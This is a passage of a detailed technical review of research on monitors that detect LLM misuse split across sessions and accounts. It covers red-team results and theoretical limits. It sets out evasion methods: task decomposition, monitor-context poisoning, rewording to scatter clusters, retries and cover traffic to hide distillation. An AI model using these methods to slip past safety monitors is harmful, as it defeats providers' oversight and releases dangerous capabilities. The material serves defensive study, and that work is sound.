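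This works only if the pieces of a task resemble each other. Brown and colleagues argue that they usually do, because jobs that serve the same goal share subtle features that come from it. The four treasure-hunt questions would be harder to group, since a Latin motto, a railway bridge, a grid reference and some footpaths have little in common. Each question would probably land in a different cluster, and no cluster would contain enough evidence to trigger the judge.

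The judge is instructed to treat evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one session, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities or security competitions.

Comparing each request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request, and only a small share of the traffic goes to the judge. The monitor adds negligible delay to about 99% of requests.

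### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues mixed distributed attacks into recorded sessions of coding and web agents, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. They used 50 attacks and repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless traffic. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
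|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account, several settings | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The cross-account monitor did better at both traffic levels. In the last two rows, it caught the same share of campaigns as the standard monitor while refusing fewer than half as many harmless conversations. With 50 attacks, each recall figure has a standard error of roughly 5 to 7 percentage points, and resampling the harmless traffic does not reduce the error due to the small number of attacks. The comparison between the monitors is more reliable than these standard errors suggest, because both faced the same attacks.

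The standard monitor's 75% catch rate is far above the 20% in the earlier comparison. One possible reason is that a single refusal counts as catching the campaign, even though the other workers might still deliver their answers. Under this rule, a monitor that independently flagged each worker's conversation 13% of the time would catch 75% of ten-worker campaigns.

Even the strictest setting in the table produces many wrong refusals. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.47% means that about 400 harmless conversations are refused, more than the number of harmful ones. At 4.30%, the number rises to about 1,170.

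The harmless traffic also seems to contain few matched controls, which for these attacks would be sessions where security professionals examine unfamiliar programs or test systems with permission. The recorded sessions are mostly ordinary software and web tasks. According to the judge's instructions, its policy is deliberately conservative and can block legitimate defensive work. Security professionals would probably be refused far more often than the table indicates.

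#### Time to detection

With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the cross-account monitor's time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, about a third fewer than the standard monitor's 37.2. At the settings compared, the cross-account monitor also had higher recall, at 85.0% compared with 68.3%. A missed campaign counts at its full length, so some of the difference in time to detection reflects the difference in recall.

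Brown and colleagues call this measure TTD99, which suggests a 99th percentile. If so, it describes the slowest detections, but each monitor missed at least 15% of campaigns, so the campaigns counted as slowest were probably ones it never detected. The average number of steps before detection, counting only campaigns that both monitors caught, would show more clearly whether the cross-account monitor warns earlier.

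#### Why more harmless traffic reduces the advantage

Brown and colleagues report that the cross-account monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table does not show this directly, because its rows for the two traffic levels, 10 to one and 100 to one, have different false-positive rates. The gap in recall is 6 to 12 percentage points at 10 to one and 11 at 100 to one. A straight line between the two cross-account results at 100 to one gives a recall of about 74% at a false-positive rate of 2.7%, compared with 81% to 87% at 10 to one. The standard monitor ignores other conversations, so extra traffic should not change its recall at a given false-positive rate.

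The cross-account monitor works less well because harmless requests join the same clusters as the attack. Suppose a cluster holds 10 attack requests, the judge reads the 10 most suspicious requests, and 2% of harmless requests look as suspicious as the attack. If the cluster also holds 100 harmless requests, two of them look that suspicious, and about eight of the ten requests the judge reads are from the attack. With 1,000 harmless requests, 20 look that suspicious, and only about three of the ten are from the attack. Harmless requests also push clusters over the evidence threshold, so the provider has to raise the threshold or accept more reviews and more wrong refusals.

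A real service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, which would lower this monitor's recall as well as its precision.

### Six people with a full view of the monitor

Six of the paper's authors attacked successive versions of the monitor over two months. They sent more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. That is about 280 attacks per person per day, so software presumably sent many of them.

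The red-teamers had white-box access through a dashboard that showed parallel sessions side by side, so they could check whether a reworded request still joined the same cluster as the original. They could also clear the monitor's memory, open fresh sessions, and change the model under attack. Their targets were security exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve but weaker models generally could not.

Brown and colleagues sorted the attacks into four families after the exercise, and published catch counts for two of them.

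| Attack family | What the attacker does | Sessions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor-context poisoning | Plants false approvals or false monitor results in text that the judge will read | 528 of 644 (82%) |
| Sequential decomposition | Splits the task within one conversation | 29 of 29 |
| Distributed agent attacks | Splits the task across sessions and accounts | No count |
| Semantic-cover jailbreaks | Presents the attempt as ordinary code review or debugging | No count |

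Monitor-context poisoning is possible only because the judge reads text that attackers have written. The judge is instructed to treat that text as untrusted, but 116 poisoning sessions still went uncaught.

The exercise exposed two weaknesses. First, attackers could change surface details, such as file names and vocabulary, so that the monitor assigned pieces of one task to neighbouring clusters. Evidence then built up more slowly in each cluster, which delayed the review. The researchers responded by changing the monitor to collect evidence from a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one.

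The other weakness was a high false-positive rate, which occurred because ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's memory too long. In response, the researchers removed duplicates, ranked the entries by suspicion and sent only the top ones to the judge. This resembles the ranked buffer in BSD, and large clusters probably cause the same problem for this monitor that long histories caused in BSD.

The two repairs may also work against each other. Drawing evidence from several clusters makes it harder to hide an attack by scattering it, but it also gives the judge more harmless entries that it could mistake for part of an attack. The paper does not report how much each repair changed recall or the false-positive rate.

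### Why reused attacks are easier to catch

The monitor helped against standard jailbreaks, which need not split a task, although Brown and colleagues had not expected it to. It helped because people developing a jailbreak tried variants of it in successive sessions. Since the monitor groups requests by meaning, the judge could read several variants together even when the user IDs changed, whereas a standard monitor would have read each one alone.

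Tracking failures by cluster limits how many times an attacker can retry a jailbreak. Suppose each variant of a jailbreak has a 1% chance of success, and the monitor refuses everything in a cluster after ten failures. The attacker then has about a 10% chance of success with that jailbreak, no matter how many accounts they use. Account bans alone would only force the attacker to keep replacing accounts. To get more attempts, the attacker needs an idea different enough to start a new cluster.

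The monitor flagged both distributed attacks and jailbreaks more often as related activity built up in other sessions. The flag rate also rose as a conversation grew from under 2,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 8,000, but levelled off after that.

Some evidence suggests that other attackers repeat themselves too. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that in three runs of an automated attacker, the spread of attacks in embedding space fell by 37% to 39% by round 12, while the attacks succeeded more often than at the start. The exact figures mean little, because the experiment stopped once diversity had fallen by a set amount and the decline was smaller after the researchers adjusted for differences in length. Khilar notes that in one real case, the largest distillation campaign, Anthropic linked the 3,500 or more accounts because they all used one fixed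 prompt.

Still, the rising flag rate does not prove that evidence from other sessions caused the extra flags. Sessions with a lot of related activity elsewhere may have come from the most persistent attackers, or from late in the exercise, when the monitor had improved. Brown and colleagues could test this by replaying the same requests against one version of the monitor, with and without the other sessions in its memory.

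They would also need to replay harmless requests that fall into the same clusters. If a cluster full of suspicious entries makes the judge more likely to refuse anything similar, harmless users will be flagged more often too. The red-teamers had already found one version of this problem.

The participants also had little reason to avoid repeating attacks, because they could clear the memory whenever evidence built up. An attacker who knew that failures would stay on record might vary the attacks more from the start. That would take more effort and might make the attacks weaker, but the exercise did not measure either effect.

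### What the catch rates leave open

The two published counts cover 673 sessions, or 23% of the total. Neither covers distributed agent attacks, the family the researchers designed the monitor for. The perfect score on sequential decomposition is weak evidence of the value of combining accounts, because the standard monitor already caught nearly all such attacks in the earlier comparison. The score also comes from only 29 sessions, so it is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 12%.

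Sessions contained more than 30 attacks on average, so some attacks in a caught session may have succeeded before or after the refusal. The paper reports neither an attack success rate for the exercise nor a false-positive rate for the versions that the red-teamers attacked. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and partially complete tasks.

The counts seem to pool all those versions, which makes the 82% hard to interpret. Suppose 444 of the 644 poisoning sessions targeted early versions and 200 targeted the last one. The 528 caught sessions could then include 195 of the last version's 200, or 98%, but they could also include only 128, or 64%, if the early versions caught 400 instead of 333. A count for each version would show whether the repairs helped, although a flat catch rate could hide progress because attackers also improve with practice.

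Brown and colleagues do not report having new attackers try to get past the finished monitor. They describe the final algorithm as a product of the failures that the exercise exposed, and they appear to have tested it on the simulated traffic. But the attacks in that traffic disguised their purpose without responding to the monitor's decisions. The finished monitor has therefore passed a largely static evaluation, and the evidence from adaptive attackers comes from earlier versions that were still changing. The stateful monitors for image classifiers also withstood their developers' adaptive attacks, but outsiders later broke them.

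The test environment differed from a real service in ways that could favour either side. Red-teamers could work in isolated copies of the monitor's memory, and the paper describes no harmless traffic in them. If there was none, attackers could not hide their activity among ordinary use, and every entry in a cluster was part of an attack. The simulated tests suggest this would make detection considerably easier.

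Clearing the memory helped the attackers because they could rehearse an attack, learn which parts raised suspicion and start again with a clean record. On a real service, opening a new account does not erase the failures stored in a cluster. Real attackers also cannot normally see suspicion scores, so they would probably need more attempts to learn the same things.

The user IDs were free, and losing one had no consequences. If a provider had banned the account after every caught session, the attackers would have lost up to 557 accounts across the two families with published counts. How much this would matter depends on the price of replacements. Help Net Security describes a hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, so the keys' owners pay for its use. It also describes a reseller that advertises model access for around ten cents per million tokens.

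The paper does not give the hours worked or the money spent, so it is hard to say how much effort an evasion took. The results also may not carry over to other tasks or to cheaper versions of the monitor. Sun and colleagues adapted the design to use a much smaller judge model, and their version stopped no attacks within their limits on false positives.

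## Theory: what no monitor can do when accounts cannot be linked

A monitor may stop no attacks because its judge model is weak or its threshold is badly placed, and better engineering could fix either. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues asked how much of the failure would remain if the monitor were ideal. They imagine a defender who sees every request so far, knows exactly which accounts the provider can link, has unlimited computing power and is told without error what each answer would supply. This defender could copy any weaker monitor's decisions by ignoring the extra information, so no real monitor working from the same records can do anything this defender cannot.

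The one thing the ideal defender does not know is who combines the answers.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose two worlds have identical logs, but the four accounts that ask the treasure-hunt questions belong to one contestant in the first world and to four strangers in the second.

Suppose the same monitor runs in both worlds, with the same random numbers if it uses any. It receives the same first request in each, so it makes the same first decision. The logs are still identical when the second request arrives, so the second decision is the same too, and so on to the end. If the monitor releases all four answers, the contestant finds the prize in the first world and nobody finds it in the second. The provider cannot tell from its log whether an attack succeeded, so it cannot work out its attack success rate either. A monitor that blocks everything protects the prize, but the provider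 still doesn't know which world it is in.

Further analysis of the same requests does not help, because embeddings, summaries, classifier scores, draft answers and even a model retrained on the traffic all derive from the request log and so come out the same in both worlds. Sun and colleagues prove this for any signal whose computation does not depend on who shares answers. A filter on the model's output could still make an answer less useful to the attacker, but it would also make it less useful to the four strangers.

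The proof no longer applies if the contestant's software leaves a trace across the four accounts, because the logs then differ. Khilar's timing study looks for such traces and also proves when none exist. If each worker process in the attacker's software keeps to its own account and the workers run independently, their timestamps follow the same distribution as those of unrelated customers running batch jobs. The timestamps are equally uninformative if the attacker sends requests at random times through randomly chosen accounts. A timing test that wrongly flags at most 1% of such harmless customers will catch at most 1% of such campaigns. An attacker can therefore create the situation that Sun and colleagues assume, at least as far as timing goes.

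### What blocking costs when the attacker has one attempt

A provider that cannot tell the two worlds apart can still block some requests, but harmless users will lose answers as a result. Sun and colleagues calculate the rate of this tradeoff.

Suppose that, besides the contestant, 40 people ask about the motto, 10 about the bridge, 60 about grid references and 200 about the footpaths. All 310 are matched controls. The contestant needs all four answers, so the provider only has to withhold one, and the bridge question is the cheapest to withhold because the fewest harmless people ask it. For each protected task h, let d_h be the number of matched controls for its least-requested piece, and add these up over all the tasks:

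D = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + …

Let B be the number of matched controls that the provider expects to block during one campaign. The best monitor can then reduce the attack success rate, measured on the task it protects least, to

attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

With one riddle, D is 10. If the provider is willing to block two enthusiasts on average, B is 2 and the contestant succeeds 80% of the time. To stop the contestant every time, the provider has to block all ten enthusiasts.

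The contestant's bridge question is equally likely to be any of the eleven, so the provider must block each enthusiast with the same probability as the contestant. A 20% chance of stopping the contestant therefore means blocking 10 × 20% = 2 enthusiasts on average, and targeting any of the other three questions would block more legitimate users. The provider can achieve this rate by making one random draw per campaign, with a 20% chance of blocking every bridge question. If it protects several riddles, it should use the same draw for all of them. With two riddles, each protected 20% of the time, an attacker wins at least one prize 80% of the time under a shared draw and 96% of the time under separate draws.

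The theorem has five assumptions:

- The attacker fixes the requests, their order and the accounts in advance, and tries each request once. This helps the provider.
- The listed requests are the only way to complete the task. This also helps the provider, since a real attacker might find another route.
- Nothing in the log makes any one of the matching requests more likely than another to be the attacker's.
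- No request serves two protected tasks. This helps the attacker, because otherwise one block could disrupt several tasks.
- The provider knows which piece of each task has the fewest harmless requests.

Sun and colleagues apply the formula to a benchmark of 91 programming tasks, which need 365 pieces of functionality in total and have 11,393 matched controls. D is 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of the matched controls. If the provider may block only 1% of them, B is about 114 and at least 94% of attacks succeed. The fourth assumption makes a moderate difference. When 80% of the pieces serve more than one task, the share of matched controls that must be blocked to stop every attack falls from 17.5% to 13.4%.

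The supply of harmless requests matters more. The benchmark includes only tasks for which every piece has at least ten matched controls, and language models wrote those controls. If nobody except the contestant asked about the bridge, the provider could block the question without affecting anyone else. The less often other customers ask for a task's rarest piece, the less the bound limits a monitor, and public chat logs do not show how often real customers ask for such pieces.

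### New customers and returning ones

The third assumption can fail in the provider's favour. Suppose the ten enthusiasts all use their railway club's account, which has a years-long history of bridge questions, while the contestant arrives on a new account. The provider can block the first bridge question from any account and allow later ones. This stops the contestant from winning the prize, and the club misses only the answer to its first question. But if each enthusiast opens a new account to ask a single question, the same rule blocks all ten.

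Let g be the share of matched controls that this rule blocks when it is always on, and let the provider switch it on for a campaign with probability λ. Then

share of matched controls blocked = λg, and attack success = 1 − λ.

In the benchmark's most favourable arrangement, all harmless requests for a given piece come from one lasting group of accounts. The rule then blocks one matched control per task, or 91 of the 11,393, so g is 0.80%. If every harmless request comes from a new account, g is 17.54%. A provider allowed to block 1% of matched controls can stop every attack in the first case and about 6% in the second, even though the requests are worded identically in both.

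The same monitor could therefore work well on a service whose business customers return every day and fail on one where most people arrive with fresh free accounts. A tester can also decide the result, perhaps without noticing, by choosing how to assign harmless requests to accounts. A realistic test would copy the pattern of new and returning customers on the service in question.

Even the favourable case depends on the attacker looking like a new user. The hacktivist who used stolen API keys inherited the key owners' histories, and a contestant who obtained the railway club's password would gain the club's privileges.

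### Retries and feedback

Attackers can usually try again after a block, and so can harmless users. Let R be the number of attempts each of them makes at a request before giving up. Let β be the share of all matched-control requests, including retries, that the provider blocks. Finally, let d be the share of harmless users whom the provider would have to turn away completely in order to stop every attack. In the exchangeable case, d is the sum over all tasks of the share who want each task's least-requested piece. The lowest achievable attack success rate is then

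attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d[R − (R − 1)β])).

When R is 1, this reduces to the one-attempt bound. The table sets β at 1% and uses two values of d: 0.0506, from an intermediate case that Sun and colleagues work through, and 0.0080, for the returning customers above.

| Attempts allowed | Attack success, d = 0.0506 | Harmless users turned away, d = 0.0506 | Attack success, d = 0.0080 |
|---|---|---|---|
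| 1 | 80% | 1.00% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 0.50% | 37% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.20% | 75% |
| 16 | 99% | 0.06% | 92% |

The provider's best policy is to pick one piece of the task and refuse every attempt at it in the campaigns where the block is active. Harmless users who want that piece also try R times, and each refusal counts towards the provider's allowance, β. When R is 16, one blocked harmless user uses up as much of that allowance as 16 blocked users who each try once, so the provider has to activate the block much less often.

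Much of the rise in the table therefore comes from how refusals are counted. Sun and colleagues also give the bound for a provider that counts a harmless user as turned away only if every attempt fails. If f is the share of harmless users turned away, the bound is max(0, 1 − f/d), which does not depend on R. With f at 1% and d at 0.0506, the bound on attack success stays at 80% however often people retry. Neither count fully captures the effect on harmless users. Stopping every attack at 16 attempts means refusing 46% of matched-control requests, although it turns away only 5% of harmless users. But counting by user treats someone who gets an answer on the sixteenth try as unharmed.

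A stronger reason to worry about retries is that real monitors are inconsistent. The ideal defender recognises the bridge question in any wording, so it can refuse all 16 versions. A real monitor lets some versions through, and an attacker who sees which requests pass can look for them. Let r_i be the chance that request i passes with the best wording and account history the attacker can find. With R independent attempts at each request, the attacker completes the task with probability

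[1 − (1 − r₁)ᴿ] × [1 − (1 − r₂)ᴿ] × …

With an even chance for each of the four treasure-hunt questions, this gives the earlier figures of 6% for one attempt at each and 88% for five. As long as every r_i is above zero, the probability of success approaches 1 as R grows. The provider can prevent this only by reducing r_i to zero for at least one question. If the contestant's requests are indistinguishable from the enthusiasts', the provider must also refuse the enthusiasts every time they ask that question.

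The formula assumes that the monitor does not remember failed attempts, so it does not cover monitors like the one Brown and colleagues red-teamed.

Feedback also helps the contestant more than the provider. The contestant learns from a refusal that a particular wording failed, but the provider does not learn whether it refused a contestant or an enthusiast, so it cannot use its refusals to correct the monitor. Sun and colleagues' replay experiments show that standard learning algorithms can exploit this advantage.

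### How much distillation can hide in ordinary traffic

Withholding one essential answer stops a decomposition attack, but withholding a few answers does little against a distillation campaign, which collects thousands of answers, none of them essential. That volume also gives the provider more to analyse. In an October 2026 study, Khilar assumes that payment, network and device records have failed to link the accounts, and asks what can be learned from the queries alone.

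The worst case for the provider is a campaign that behaves exactly like a group of harmless users. Suppose such a group appears in a share π of ordinary weeks, and the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most a share α of all ordinary weeks. The monitor can then detect the campaign in at most α/π of the weeks when it runs. For example, if university classes produce the same pattern of queries every other week (π = 50%) and α is 1%, the limit is 2%. The monitor can't distinguish campaign weeks from class weeks, so it fires at the same rate in both. If that rate were above 2%, the false alarms in class weeks alone would exceed the 1% limit.

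If the harmless group appears only once in 200 weeks, α/π is 200% and rules nothing out. The theorem therefore matters for campaigns that imitate something common. A reseller that relays its customers' requests comes closest to doing this. But an account that mixes many people's sessions may be less coherent than any real customer's, and Khilar leaves to future work the question of whether a monitor could exploit that.

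#### A small difference buys time

Most campaigns will differ slightly from ordinary traffic. If the difference persists, evidence builds up from week to week, and the best possible test detects the campaign after an average of about

ln(1/α) / I weeks,

where I is the relative entropy between weekly scores with and without the campaign, which measures how much evidence a typical week adds. With α at 1%, the numerator is 4.6. If I is 1, detection takes about five weeks. If the attacker adds enough cover traffic to reduce I to 0.1, it takes 46.

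This test requires knowing both score distributions. Khilar also describes a practical version that learns from past traffic, but it limits how much evidence one week can add. With 320 past windows for comparison, even a blatant campaign takes about three weeks to flag. Both versions work only if the campaign keeps running and the attacker has not contaminated the history. If a lab needs eight weeks of data, an alarm in week 46 would probably come too late to stop it.

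#### The square-root law

Suppose the attacker wants answers to maths problems, and a share p of ordinary queries are about maths. The attacker is hardest to detect when sending the kinds of queries that real users send, with the share of maths raised slightly. Over n queries, the number of maths queries that can stay hidden beyond the pn that ordinary users would have sent is about

√(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α)).

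In the public chat log that Khilar used, the share of queries on maths, p, is 1.48%. A campaign of 1,640 queries a week sends 19,680 in twelve weeks. The same number of ordinary queries would include about 291 on maths, and the attacker can hide about 51 more. With four times the traffic, the attacker could hide only twice as many extra maths queries.

The law limits only the extra queries. An attacker who copies the ordinary mix exactly still collects pn useful answers, a number that grows in direct proportion to the traffic. At the scale of the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has described, 151 million exchanges, this would come to about 2.2 million maths answers, compared with roughly 4,500 hidden extras. Only one query in 68 is useful, which is expensive for an attacker who pays for every query, but a relay's customers pay for their own queries.

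The calculation also lets the monitor know which accounts to watch. If it does not know, the attacker can pose as users who mostly ask about maths. When such users make up a share q of A accounts, the number of impostors that can stay hidden for w weeks is about

√(2Aq ln(1/α) / (w(1 − q))).

With 100,000 accounts, a q of 0.25% and twelve weeks, about 14 impostors could hide among 250 genuine maths users.

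#### Combining content with timing

Spreading queries over more accounts makes each account's content less suspicious, but it can leave evidence in the timing. Suppose a content monitor's score for an account grows as ε√v after v queries, and the monitor flags the account when the score reaches z. A campaign of n queries then needs at least nε²/z² accounts to avoid a flag. For n = 100,000, ε = 0.1 and z = 3, that is about 111 accounts. If the software has only 20 workers, they must switch to a new account at least 91 times, and each switch can leave a timing trace as one account's answer ends and another's request begins.

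An attacker can avoid every such move by running 111 workers at once, each with its own account. Khilar calls the trade-off real but narrow. Combining the two kinds of evidence makes an attack harder to arrange but does not remove the underlying limit.

### Ways round the bounds, and who pays for them

These results depend on the provider having no independent evidence of who shares answers. The retry results also depend on attackers being able to make further attempts easily. A provider can try to change either condition.

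Identity checks provide evidence that requests do not contain. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that requires a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Scans, digital IDs and temporary paper documents are rejected. The verification company Persona stores the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example during an appeal. Both companies may have to disclose the data under a valid legal demand.

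A contestant with four accounts would then need four convincing identities. But a railway enthusiast would have to show a passport to ask about a bridge, and people who have no suitable document, or who have reason to fear a legal demand for their records, might lose access. Anthropic requires the identity check only for a few uses, so it is less intrusive but also prevents less misuse. Determined attackers can also obtain other people's identities, as the operator of the covert life-science platform apparently did within weeks of a ban.

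Payment records, which helped Anthropic link some of DeepSeek's accounts, are less intrusive because paying customers already provide them. A provider that relies on them must either exclude people who cannot pay by an accepted method or leave free accounts unlinked. It may also mistake a family or small firm sharing one card for a single actor.

Making accounts expensive raises the cost of retrying without identifying account owners. If each treasure-hunt question passes 20% of the time and every attempt needs a new account, the contestant uses 20 accounts on average. The prize then costs $20 if accounts are $1 each, and $1,000 if they are $50. Honest newcomers must pay the same price, which is a far greater burden for a student than for a state-backed group. Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could let people prove they are entitled to an account without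 revealing who they are, but someone would still have to check each person's entitlement before issuing a credential.

A provider can also limit what attackers do with the answers. On several recent Claude models, only the account that created a piece of the model's reasoning, or a linked account, can use that reasoning in later requests. Anthropic says this makes it harder for distillers to move harvested transcripts to new accounts after a ban. A harmless customer who moves a conversation between unlinked accounts presumably faces the same restriction.

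Anthropic combined this restriction with a classifier, account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The company says distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, as reported in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Both outlets give a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but neither says whether that is per request or per account. Charging for blocked queries directly discourages retries, but it also charges harmless users when the monitor wrongly blocks them.

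This approach suits distillation because the provider can keep the model's reasoning, which is the most valuable material, in a form that only the provider can read. It can't do the same with the year the bridge opened, because the contestant can write that on a piece of paper. For such answers, the provider would have to restrict the capability itself, for example by offering it only to authorised customers. This protects the prize, but it also denies access to everyone who has a good reason to ask but no authorisation.

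Providers can also create new evidence by experiment. Khilar proposes slowing a suspected group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether other accounts take over its work. Because the weeks are random, the provider can calculate exactly how likely a coincidence would be, even if ordinary traffic is changing. The slowdowns, spread over twelve weeks in Khilar's design, also affect the harmless accounts in the group. The test detects shared work whether or not it is harmful. In simulations, a legitimate team that moved its jobs to other accounts triggered it in 82% to 98% of runs.

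## Replay tests with fresh accounts and retries

Real monitors may fall well short of the theoretical limit on what an ideal monitor can do. Sun and colleagues measured this gap in August 2026 by replaying the same set of requests through ten policies while varying their order, the accounts that sent them and the number of retries.

### Attacks and controls that pass the same tests

The researchers began with 500 synthetic programming tasks, each with an unauthorised purpose, and ran them only in a sandbox. They used nine for development and confirmed that two commercial models refused the other 491. The attacker was a downloadable Qwen model with its refusals removed. A task could qualify only if the attacker failed to complete it alone. The attacker then split the task into two to six requests, one for each function the finished program needed. The researchers kept the task only if every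 answer passed its tests and the assembled program worked.

Only 262 of the 491 tasks qualified. The attack failed on the other 47% even with no monitor in place, usually because a piece of code did not work. The attack success rates below cover only the qualifying tasks, so the rate without a defence is 100% by construction.

Language models then rewrote each request to fit harmless settings, varying the language, organisation and tone. A rewrite became a matched control only if the service's answer passed the same tests as the answer to the attack request. The main dataset, also used to illustrate the theory, contains the 91 tasks for which every piece has at least ten controls. It has 365 pieces and 11,393 controls in all. For background traffic, the researchers added 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations.

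The researchers divided the tasks by family so that training, attacker practice, threshold setting and final testing each used different families. The main test covers 21 of the 91 tasks, from 20 families. Another 23 tasks, from 11 families that no monitor or attacker had trained on, test whether the results carry over. The caps allowed a policy to block at most 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of background requests. If a threshold broke either cap in the final test, the researchers reported the overrun instead of adjusting the threshold.

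### Swapping the attacker's role

Suppose the contestant's question about the railway bridge happens to be shorter than the ten enthusiasts' versions. A monitor that blocks short bridge questions would catch the contestant every time and never block an enthusiast. But this perfect score would result from how the testers wrote their examples, since a real contestant could send a longer question.

Sun and colleagues prevent this by keeping the text, order, accounts and monitor's decisions fixed, and changing only whose answer the attacker collects. Over 64 rounds, each of the equivalent requests serves as the attacker's request almost equally often. A monitor that blocks only the short bridge question now catches the contestant in about one round in 11 and blocks an enthusiast in the rest.

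The swap assumes that an attacker can use any wording a harmless user might use, so the results cannot support that assumption. A monitor that judges wording alone will block any single piece at about the same rate for attackers and controls. The experiment can still show how well monitors choose which pieces to block, how many harmless requests they block by mistake, and what happens when attackers retry.

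### Ten policies, one attempt

| Policy | How it decides | Attack success, main test | Controls blocked, main test | Attack success, unseen families | Controls blocked, unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Allows everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Keyword scorer | Scores words and letter sequences in the current request | 94.61% | 1.32% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | Uses a small public safety model to judge the current request | 100% | 0% | 99.01% | 0.32% |
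| TwinGate | Compares each request with all earlier ones | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cluster monitor, after Brown and colleagues | Groups similar requests and sends suspicious groups to a judge model | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Cumulative monitor | Judges the current request with a running summary and related earlier requests | 97.64% | 0.64% | 2.54% | 64.73% |
| Direct judge | Judges the request with related earlier ones and descriptions of protected tasks | 94.44% | 1.38% | 48.60% | 19.04% |
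| Capability ledger | Records what each request provides, then judges the records | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Prototype matcher | Matches requests to 365 known pieces and tracks which it has released | 93.88% | 1.42% | 83.47% | 4.56% |
| Exact ledger (privileged) | Knows exactly which piece each request supplies, and tracks them across all accounts | 0% | 22.34% | 0% | 25.49% |

On the main test, only the cumulative monitor stopped any attacks while staying within both caps, and it still let 97.64% through. The keyword scorer, direct judge and prototype matcher stopped slightly more attacks but blocked too many controls. Granite Guardian blocked almost as many background requests as the cap allowed, but no matched controls.

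Most of this failure comes from the cap rather than poor recognition. In the 91-task dataset, disrupting a quarter of the tasks blocks at least 2.23% of the controls. An ideal defender with perfect recognition, limited to blocking 1% of controls, could therefore stop only about 12% of tasks, by concentrating on those with the fewest controls. Average attack success would still be about 88%, roughly ten percentage points lower than with the cumulative monitor.

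Thresholds also transferred badly. The cumulative monitor stopped nearly every attack on the unseen families, but it also blocked almost two thirds of the controls. When the researchers chose new thresholds directly on those families, which favours the monitors, the best policy within the 1% cap on blocked controls let 96.29% of attacks through. Raising the cap to 10% reduced this to 60.25%. The capability ledger, which had blocked nothing, reached 43.22% once it could block 24.70% of controls, so its original result was due more to a badly placed threshold than to a useless score.

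#### Why the retested designs did so much worse

TwinGate caught 77% of harmful goals in its developers' tests. Sun, Li and colleagues also attacked it with rewording and a method that used the monitor's parameters. Attack success peaked at 18%, and further attempts did not meaningfully increase it. They explain that failed attempts stay in TwinGate's memory and make later fragments of the same goal easier to recognise.

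The harmless requests are probably the main reason for the difference. TwinGate's original test included few if any harmless requests matched to the attack fragments, so a threshold could flag many fragments without flagging ordinary users. In the replay, any threshold that flags the fragments also flags the matching harmless requests.

The adaptation was itself flawed because it cut each request to 64 tokens, less than 5% of a typical one. After the researchers fixed this, TwinGate distinguished protected capabilities from background traffic moderately well, with an AUC of 0.78. But nearly all its similarity scores were above 0.999, which left no usable threshold.

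The replay's cluster monitor was also weaker than the original. Brown and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, while the replay used a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters for all four policies that rely on a judge. The researchers running the replay had planned to use one with 35 billion but found it too expensive. A better judge might not have helped much, since the larger model had an AUC of only 0.758 when asked directly whether a small set of requests completed a task. To catch every complete set, it had to wrongly flag 48.3% of the others.

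The cumulative monitor adapts the sequential monitor of Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues. When Pramod and colleagues tested that design, it processed one conversation at a time, so it did not have to identify which requests belonged together. In the replay, the monitor has to try to do this from a stream that mixes many people's work.

### What perfect recognition adds

The privileged policy does not have to work out what a request means. It has an exact ledger of the pieces of each task that the service has already released, and it blocks any request that would complete the set. For example, once the service has given out the motto, bridge and grid-reference answers, whether to one user or several, the policy refuses everyone who asks about the footpaths.

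This stops every attack, but it can block a piece that more people need. Refusing the footpath question affects 200 walkers, whereas refusing the bridge question would have affected ten enthusiasts. On one set of 2,167 controls, the exact ledger blocked 22.35%, compared with 17.12% for a defender who knew the whole sequence of requests in advance. Having to decide as requests arrived therefore led the ledger to block about 31% more controls.

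Sun and colleagues then tracked accumulation by account, with a separate exact ledger for each. Attackers used a new account for every request, so no account held more than one piece. Every attack succeeded, and the policy blocked no controls. A reference policy that was given the information about who pooled answers stopped every attack, also without blocking any controls. Recognition was perfect in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the information or assumptions each policy used about who shares answers.

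Whether blocking a quarter of matched controls is acceptable depends partly on how rare they are. In one replay, matched controls made up only 0.061% of harmless requests, so blocking 25.49% of them would refuse about 0.016% of all harmless requests. A provider might accept this to prevent a sufficiently serious harm. Sun and colleagues instead cap the block rate among matched controls at 1%, so that unrelated traffic does not dilute it. That cap is a choice about how to treat people who want the same answers as an attacker, and a provider more willing to block those people would judge more of the monitors useful from the same data.

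### What one retry changes

In the retry tests, an attacker whose request is blocked can retry with different wording, cover traffic or account. The researchers set aside four tested alternatives for each piece, allowing up to five attempts.

They first checked that the benchmark could detect a good defence by looking for a case in which monitors work well. On average, two policies did very well when attackers had one attempt, counting only the settings in which each policy kept within the cap on controls.

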